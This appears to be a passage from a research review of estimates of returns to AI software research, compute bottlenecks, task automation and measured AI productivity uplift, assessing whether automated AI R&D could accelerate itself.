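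Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. If so, that would count against the view that software gains require ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Software progress could therefore account for nearly all the gains in capability and still depend on a growing supply of chips for research.

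## Estimates of the returns to software research

With AI doing all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress would speed up if the returns to software research (r) were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1. Central estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method of estimating r divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, with both measured in doublings. If efficiency triples in a year, which is 1.58 doublings, while the research staff doubles, r is 1.58. The method needs only two average growth rates, which are often the only data available.

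Simple division is exact only if efficiency and effort both grow steadily. Otherwise, some of the measured progress may come from an early period when improvements were easy to find, and that part would fade even if effort kept growing as before.

For example, Erdil and colleagues found that the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55 percent a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the whole Jones law to the same data, they got an r of 0.83. With that value, 23 percent more tests each year can sustain only 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast, so under the fitted law its growth rate should have been falling by about a sixth each year.

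### Fitting the whole growth law

Researchers can estimate λ and β separately from efficiency measurements taken at many dates, then divide one by the other. The law has three unknowns, which are λ, β and a constant that sets the overall pace. Estimating all three requires at least four efficiency measurements, and more when random variation affects the data.

Taking logarithms turns the law into an equation that an ordinary regression can fit:

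log(growth rate of A) = constant + λ · log R − β · log A

This fails whenever measured efficiency stalls or falls, because its growth rate is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. American productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. Measuring growth over longer intervals can avoid the problem, but effort then changes more within each interval, which makes the equation less accurate. A regression also can't separate λ from β if effort and efficiency always rise together.

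Erdil and colleagues prefer to include chance in the law itself. In their models, efficiency drifts upward with small random movements, and in some versions it also jumps, as Stockfish's did when it adopted neural networks. They then look for the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. This works best with plentiful data, but it requires an assumption about how luck works. Researchers working in the same month might have independent luck, or they might all have a good or bad month together. There is little theoretical basis for choosing between these assumptions, and the choice changes the estimates substantially.

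Even for Stockfish, with 255 measurements, the evidence that effort matters is modest. Erdil and colleagues fitted two models to the first 80 percent of the data, one that included effort and one that ignored it. The model that included effort predicted the rest only slightly better.

Most fields have no such record, only an average rate of progress over a decade or two. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues use a *Bayesian* method, which starts from a wide spread of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their 90 percent range for r was 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data, and a single growth rate for computer vision narrowed it to 0.8 to 2.4.

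Much of that precision comes from the starting assumptions Erdil and colleagues chose. These make steady growth the typical case, so their median of 1.44 for computer vision is almost the same as the 1.45 from simple division. A single growth rate also can't show whether the Jones law fits the field.

### Estimates by field

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes Erdil and colleagues' results for five fields. It gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data, and concludes that self-sustaining acceleration is possible but the evidence for it isn't strong. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the Bayesian method to language models and used OpenAI's growth to make a separate estimate.

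Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) use judgment to adjust earlier estimates. The newest estimate is Tadepalli's, from October 2026.

| Field | Efficiency data | Measure of effort | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 measurements, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
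| Computer vision | Training efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed halved every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
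| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Average growth rate | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Average growth rate | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 3-fold a year, 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – | Ho and Whitfill |
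| Algorithms in general | 28% a year over several decades | American programming jobs and computer science degrees, 1970–2014 | 4 | – | Forethought |
| AI software | Judgment | Judgment | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | Forethought |
| AI software | Judgment | Judgment | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Running language models | 2.5-fold a year | Laboratory staff since late 2022 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

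The ranges from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill cover 90 percent of the probability, and Tadepalli's covers 95 percent.

The figure of 3.54 is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and it has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues took a paper's finding that algorithms had helped these solvers at least as much as hardware, and combined it with Moore's law to get a doubling every two years.

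Forethought gets its range of 1 to 4 by raising the field estimates. Better training methods multiply with other improvements, such as better prompts and tools, and they also make models more capable. Forethought thinks each of these two effects could as much as double r. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing.

Tadepalli measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them, because that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips. The estimate relies mainly on the falling price of openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for hardware improvements, Tadepalli finds that the compute needed to reach that score fell 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates from training gives 2.5-fold, which Tadepalli compares with staff growth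 of about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli also estimates a second ratio, for how quickly AI takes over research tasks that only people could do before, at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if both ratios are above 1. Both are above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 11 percent for staff growth.

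### How Davidson and Houlden reach 1.2

Davidson and Houlden estimate r for a future in which AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips. They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable models | Doubling training efficiency helps research about as much as doubling the number of AI copies twice | 2.8 |
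| Improvements after pretraining | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | Extra researchers can't run ever more experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | Researchers can't pick the easy improvements that each new scale opens up | 1.7 |
| Returns that worsen over time | Further progress by 2030 will use up some of the remaining improvements | 1.2 |

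Davidson and Houlden then allow r to be up to three times higher or lower, a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With this range, their simulations give about a 60 percent chance of initial acceleration.

The cut from 3 to 1.7 depends on comparing two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured efficiency in reaching a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months. But OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so some of the difference may come from the different years covered.

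The cut in r from 4 to 3 may be too small. Davidson and Houlden assume that labor and compute each have a weight of one-half in research effort. If compute had grown as fast as labor and then stopped, r should fall by half, to 2, and the later adjustments would bring it to about 0.8. They make a smaller cut because, they argue, the most important experiments use about as much compute as the largest training runs. Those runs grew too, so companies couldn't run more of these experiments, and the extra compute may have helped less than its growth suggests.

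Their r also differs from the r in the Jones law because it already includes labor's weight, s, of 0.5. Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so λ/β is 2.4. Multiplying by s gives the figure of 1.2, which is therefore a loop gain.

As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimate r without counting gains in capability. They lower the starting value from 1.4 to about 1 because better training methods save less compute in running models than in training them. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to allow for other ways of saving compute when running models, such as storing their numbers with less precision.

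### What counts as research effort

The choice of input can determine whether the estimate of r is above or below 1. If a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency triples every year while its staff doubles and its research compute grows 3.3-fold, using staff as the input gives an r of 1.58, but using compute gives 0.92.

OpenAI's figures show the same pattern. Ho and Whitfill estimate that each year its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its compute 3.7-fold, and they assume that efficiency tripled. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.29, and counting only compute gives 0.85. They combine the two by giving compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which yields 0.96. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 percent. The share is about 75 percent if the calculation includes stock given to employees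 but counts only research staff.

Estimates that count only staff attribute gains from added compute to researchers. In the most extreme case, where progress depends only on compute and adding researchers does nothing, efficiency in the hypothetical laboratory would still triple while the staff doubled, so the estimate would still be 1.58. A regression on staff alone has the same problem if staff and compute always grew together.

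If compute is given a weight of two-thirds, that laboratory's research effort grows 2.8-fold a year and r is 1.07. Doubling only the staff would then raise efficiency by 0.36 doublings in the long run, less than a quarter of the estimate based on staff count alone. By the same reasoning, Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates should be divided by three if compute for experiments is fixed, which puts them below 1. The size of this correction depends on how well labor can replace compute.

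Leaving out an input can also make the estimate of r too low. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which owe much to work on computer vision. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. They add that the number of academic ideas may overstate their importance, because it is often unclear whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

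Tadepalli's estimate counts only staff. Using Ho and Whitfill's mix of staff and compute would lower it from 1.07 to 0.80, and counting the work that AI already does would lower it further. A higher estimate of software progress would raise the estimated returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some earlier analyses used overly conservative estimates of that progress. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI rises from 0.96 to 1.6 if training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, and to 2.0 if it grows tenfold a year, the rate Ho now considers most likely.

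### Talent

Measuring research effort by headcount ignores differences in researchers' ability. Tadepalli points out that under the Jones law, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If laboratories hired better people over time, effort grew faster than headcount, and the true r is lower than the headcount-based estimate.

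In the example where staff doubles and efficiency triples, the average researcher would have to become 50 percent more productive every year to bring r down from 1.58 to the threshold of 1. Fast hiring may instead have lowered average productivity. If productivity fell by 10 percent a year, r would be 1.87.

Most estimates count how many copies of an AI researcher the chips can run, but leave out improvements in its ability, which also matter. Ord therefore regards models that include only efficiency as something of a lower bound. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for ability would raise or lower r. A more intelligent researcher might be worth a great many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it to measure progress would lower r.

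### Narrow fields

Chess has the best data, but a chess engine has little in common with a language model. Stockfish's developers can test a change by having the program play games, while the benefit of a change to a language model may show up only in a large training run. Forethought considers chess, logic solvers and linear programming less relevant to AI than image recognition, and gives them less weight.

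The figures also measure different things in different fields. The computer vision figures concern training, and the reinforcement learning figures concern how much practice a system needs. Neither directly determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

Defenders of a high r can reply that the estimates closest to today's AI are no lower than the one for chess. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, based on paper counts, is 1.89, with a range entirely above 1. Tadepalli's figure for running language models is also higher than the one for chess. But this argument depends on how accurately research effort is measured, and r for language models falls below 1 when the measure is OpenAI's staff and compute.

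The choice of fields may also bias the estimates upward, because researchers are more likely to measure progress in fields that have made some. A survey cited by Forethought found that close to half of the algorithm types it covered had barely improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year.

### Limits to further improvement

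Once software is as good as it can be, the returns to further research (r) must be zero. Past returns could therefore be a poor guide to future ones if AI takes over research when few improvements are left.

Forethought replies that there is little reason to expect the limit to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first animals able to do science, but they aren't necessarily the most intelligent animals possible. To estimate the remaining room for improvement, Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28 operations to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They think AI could become far more efficient than that, because people learn from little data, spend much of their time on unrelated subjects and have brains with physical constraints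 that computers don't share. In total, they expect room for a 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold improvement.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these numbers include a lot of guesswork. The gains would also be far larger than any on record. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the distance on a logarithmic scale. With their middle estimate of that distance, software would improve roughly a hundredfold before progress began to slow.

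Returns could also fall because effort rises too suddenly. Past estimates come from periods when research effort grew at most a few-fold a year, while Davidson and Houlden consider a 900-fold increase in labor when AI takes over research. The Jones law sets no limit on how much research people or AIs can do at the same time. In Ho and Whitfill's example, even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion need another parameter for how well researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

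## Whether scarce compute and unautomated tasks limit the loop

A company that automated its research would gain a huge staff of AI researchers but no extra chips. Researchers have to test most ideas for better algorithms, and tests use research compute, so hardware matters even to a feedback loop that runs entirely through software.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the worry as an exchange between a skeptic and a defender. The skeptic argues that beyond some point, adding AI researchers can't help, because the chips can run only so many experiments. The defender replies that progress could still be very fast at that point. The skeptic answers that ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments, and progress must slow down if the supply of chips is fixed.

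How much reasoning can replace testing depends on the problem. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) imagines possible inventions as points in a landscape, with better ones higher up. If the heights are completely random, intelligence doesn't help, because the only way to learn about a point is to test it. If the landscape has some hidden structure, a clever researcher can work out which points to test, and AI could help a great deal.

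### A ceiling on research effort

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *CES production function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it reads:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is research compute and L is human and AI labor. The weight γ (gamma) sets the importance of compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). σ is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes one percent cheaper relative to wages.

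If σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, and ρ is therefore negative, they are *complements*. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call *Cobb-Douglas*.

When labor and compute are complements, fixed compute limits research effort, R. If both inputs equal 1 today and have equal weights, R is also 1. As labor grows without limit while compute stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative, and R approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research effort only 32-fold.

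| Labor multiplied by | Research effort at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | At ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | At ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | At ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

Forethought treats these numbers as the speed of progress itself. Under the Jones law, speed scales with R^λ, where R is effort, so with λ at 0.6, a 32-fold ceiling on effort allows only 8-fold faster progress.

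Estimates from other parts of the economy suggest a low cap on the speed-up. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI argument based on a study of American manufacturing, which put σ between labor and capital at 0.7. With equal weights, that caps the speed-up at about sixfold. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives caps from roughly 2 to 100 times.

### How fixed chips weaken the loop

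Scarce compute can weaken the loop even if it doesn't cap research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights on labor and compute, doubling labor alone raises research effort by only 41 percent. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the AI feedback elasticity s is 0.5 instead of 1. An r of 1.2 then gives a loop gain of 0.6.

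In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency took 7 percent less time than the last. With compute fixed and s at 0.5, each takes 15 percent longer. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes 21 months instead of about three. For the loop to sustain itself, r would have to be above 2. (Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already includes labor's half weight, so it shouldn't be halved again.)

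If the inputs are complements, the loop also gets weaker as it runs. With ρ at −0.2, one percent more labor adds 0.5 percent to research effort at first, but only 0.39 percent once labor has grown tenfold and 0.2 percent once it has grown a thousandfold. With r at 3, the loop gain starts at 1.5 and drops below 1 once labor has grown 32-fold. By then, research effort has risen only 4.2-fold, far short of its ceiling. If the inputs are substitutes, the loop instead gets stronger as AI labor becomes more important.

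Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the long-run conditions for self-sustaining acceleration when AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, acceleration sustains itself when r is above 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labor's weight must be above 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration sustains itself only if β is negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed team of humans would have been enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

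### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek that covered 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do, so they could estimate σ from how that mix changed with prices. If compute became half as expensive relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2 would buy four times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute would double relative to salaries. With a σ of 0.5, it would buy only 1.4 times as much, and its spending on compute would fall relative to salaries.

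They ran this regression twice, once with the raw amount of research compute and once with the number of *frontier experiments*, meaning research compute divided by the compute used for training. A frontier experiment gets more expensive as training runs grow, even while computing gets cheaper.

| Data used | σ with raw compute (standard error) | σ with frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
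| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The main estimate using raw compute implies that researchers and chips are strong substitutes. The estimate using frontier experiments suggests that they are perfect complements. It puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the model doesn't allow negative values. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

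The same history can support both conclusions because companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. Raw compute was getting cheaper, so the growing share suggests that companies were substituting it for other inputs. But frontier experiments were getting more expensive, and if compute is measured by the number of those it can run, the growing share suggests that companies couldn't replace it with other inputs.

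Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the result, but the result changes completely. The frontier-experiment estimate also has a serious flaw, though. They had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio in a news report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. This fixes the number of frontier experiments at one-third for every company in every year. Because that number never changes, the data provide very little evidence of how well researchers can replace experiments.

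The raw-compute estimate isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, below the threshold. Since chips got cheaper in the same years as training runs grew, a regression can hardly separate the two influences. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. METR (2026) lists shortages of experiments, data, and compute for training and running models among the things that could make an acceleration fizzle, but doesn't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

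### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Forethought thinks the manufacturing estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. The estimates also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need years to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganize a research program in days or weeks.

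The estimates also account for the number of workers but not for how smart or fast they are. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median guess was sixfold.

Forethought also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. Then s is 1 and the loop gain is the full r, as if compute were no constraint.

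A skeptic can reply that this holds only for experiments on models of a fixed capability. If progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. The scale-dependent improvements found by Gundlach and colleagues support this reply, since small experiments would have shown only part of their value.

Forethought answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever-smaller experiments. It adds that, if the skeptic's argument were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, where extra researchers couldn't have made up for the missing experiments, but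 weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, where they could have done so for a while. A leading laboratory may also have avoided this decline in experiments by increasing its share of the world's chips.

Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible. Unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the software, and Forethought finds it hard to believe that this would speed up progress less than tenfold. The researchers could also choose whichever route to better AI needed the least compute, such as building better tools around existing models. These judgments concern a situation nobody has observed, but so do estimates that apply factory data to AI research.

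Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range scarce compute would do little to limit the loop early on. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

The claim about the early stages is only partly right. A hundredfold increase in labor raises research effort to 10 times today's level if ρ is 0 and 6 times if ρ is −0.2, a modest difference. But whether progress keeps accelerating is much more sensitive to ρ. Davidson and Houlden's middle values imply an r of 2.4 before allowing for labor's weight. With those values and ρ at −0.2, the loop gain would fall below 1 once labor had grown 5.4-fold. The 900-fold jump in labor they consider would pass that point immediately, so progress would become about four times as fast and then start to slow.

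### More copies and more tasks

So far AI has not been able to do every research task. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. If AI writes code instantly but people still have to choose what to test, that choice soon takes up most of the time.

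Tadepalli calls the share of tasks AI can do *capability* and its output per chip on those tasks *efficiency*. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency. Greater efficiency is like having more AI researchers, and greater capability lets them do more kinds of work.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 100. If AI learns more tasks but gets no more efficient, total output can't exceed that of 200 researchers, because the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. If AI instead becomes 99 times as efficient, it can do the work of 9,900 researchers, but only on the tasks it is able to do. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output equals that of about 550 researchers if AI can do half the tasks, and about 6,800 if it can do 90 percent.

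The ceiling with unlimited AI labor is (1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could do alone, where m is the share of tasks AI can do and σ now refers to substitution between tasks. At m = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, the ceiling is 5.9 times. If σ were zero, it would be only 2 times, because people freed from half the tasks could do twice as much of the other half. The value of σ matters even more near full automation. If one percent of tasks always needed people, the ceiling would be 100 times at σ = 0 but more than 100,000 times at σ = 0.61.

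Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of its test tasks to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software, since the rest would stop if training compute stopped growing. Even so, efficiency is a weaker effect than automation in 80 percent of the simulations. In this model, slow efficiency gains are therefore more likely to stop the loop than tasks that AI can't do.

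That conclusion depends on task length being a good guide to what AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. GPT-5's results don't fit this well, since among tasks of similar length it always succeeded on some and always failed on others. If AI remains unable to do some short tasks, such as judging which direction is worth pursuing, a longer time horizon will overstate automation. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so any shortage of it would be an additional limit.

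### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe AI agents that are cheap and plentiful but can't find every kind of improvement. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents can reach only the lowest. The share of apples left on the tree is:

h · e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) · e^(−px)

Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and q are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose h is 0.4 and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Unlimited spending on agents would clear the remaining apples within their reach and reduce the share left from 50 to 30 percent. Running the agents a second time would find no more apples, because all those left are out of their reach.

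The cheapest plan is to use agents first and switch back to people once the agents' returns have fallen far enough. People then find the remaining improvements at the same percentage rate as before. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a one-time jump in progress, whereas most models of automated research predict a lasting speedup. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

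The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers some evidence for this. By early 2026, contestants had set 77 records, crediting AI systems in four of them, and had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method invented by people, had saved 21 percent. Cunningham and colleagues report a later METR test on the same problem, in which agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to human labor fell much more slowly.

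A plateau for one generation doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop, because the improvements that agents find may help build more capable agents. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, whether the loop sustains itself depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' ability and how much each one would raise the next generation's ability. If each gain in ability leads to another 1.2 times as large, the agents keep improving faster without human help. If the ratio is only 0.8, the gains shrink and add up to five times the first.

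The loop can therefore strengthen or weaken depending on how many easy improvements are available. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where trying an idea takes little compute. They expect agents to do less well in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between these models by asking how much research effort rises with each extra point on the ECI. They calculate that, with r at 1, the loop would sustain itself if each point added at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this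 is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain comes to only 9 percent per point, or about 4 percent if labor and compute each have half the weight in research effort. They expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

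## How much AI speeds up research work

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research effort rises as AI gets better. Most published figures measure something else, such as how much code AI writes or how much faster programmers think they work. People often confuse four quantities: the share of work AI does, the uplift on a task, the rise in total research effort, and the rise in the rate of progress.

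### From share of work to speed of progress

Suppose a program would take a researcher ten hours to write by hand. AI writes 90 percent of it, and the researcher spends one hour writing the rest, one hour giving instructions and three hours checking the result. The job takes five hours, so AI only doubles the speed of coding.

Coding is only half of the researcher's work. If the two halves combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling coding output raises total output by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Research effort also depends on compute, so if labor has a weight of one-half, effort rises by a factor of 1.41^0.5, or 1.19. With λ, the exponent on effort, at 0.6, progress speeds up by 11 percent.

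| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of the code that AI writes | 90% |
| Uplift on coding | 2-fold |
| Uplift on all of the researcher's work | 1.41-fold |
| Research effort | 1.19-fold |
| Rate of progress | 1.11-fold |

Even the 11 percent declines as improvements get harder to find, unless AI keeps getting better. The quantities don't always shrink in this order, though, because agents that work unsupervised on tasks nobody had time for can add to research effort without making any person faster.

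In an early survey by Anthropic, its staff reported a similar gap between share and uplift. They said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and felt 50 percent more productive. The rate of progress is the hardest of the four to observe from outside, and METR needed internal data to estimate it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Trials with experienced programmers

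A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift on a task, because chance decides when people may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial run at METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Fixing the tasks first matters because AI can increase other measures of output, such as lines of code, without making anyone more productive.

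The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers thought AI had multiplied their output per hour by 1.25, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, by nearly 40 percent.

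The slowdown occurred in a setting that was hard for AI. The programmers knew their code extremely well, the projects had high standards, and the main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones. An earlier trial that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56 percent speedup when people wrote a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues' own trial is now more useful as a warning about self-reports than as an estimate of AI's current effect.

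METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR considers these results unreliable because more programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

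Suppose programmers hold back from a trial the fifth of their work on which AI would save 80 percent of the time, and AI saves 4 percent on the rest. The trial would find a 4 percent saving, when the true saving is 19 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, adjusts for missing tasks and people and estimates a speedup of about 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to err on the high side.

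Time per task also becomes a poor measure when people run several agents at once, because someone who supervises three agents may take longer on each task and still finish more in a day. METR thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much.

### What workers report

Surveys can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but they measure beliefs. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard many times faster than by hand, though the project hardly needed one.

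The median answer for speed was threefold. The medians for value, which is closer to a contribution to research effort, ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold depending on the question's wording.

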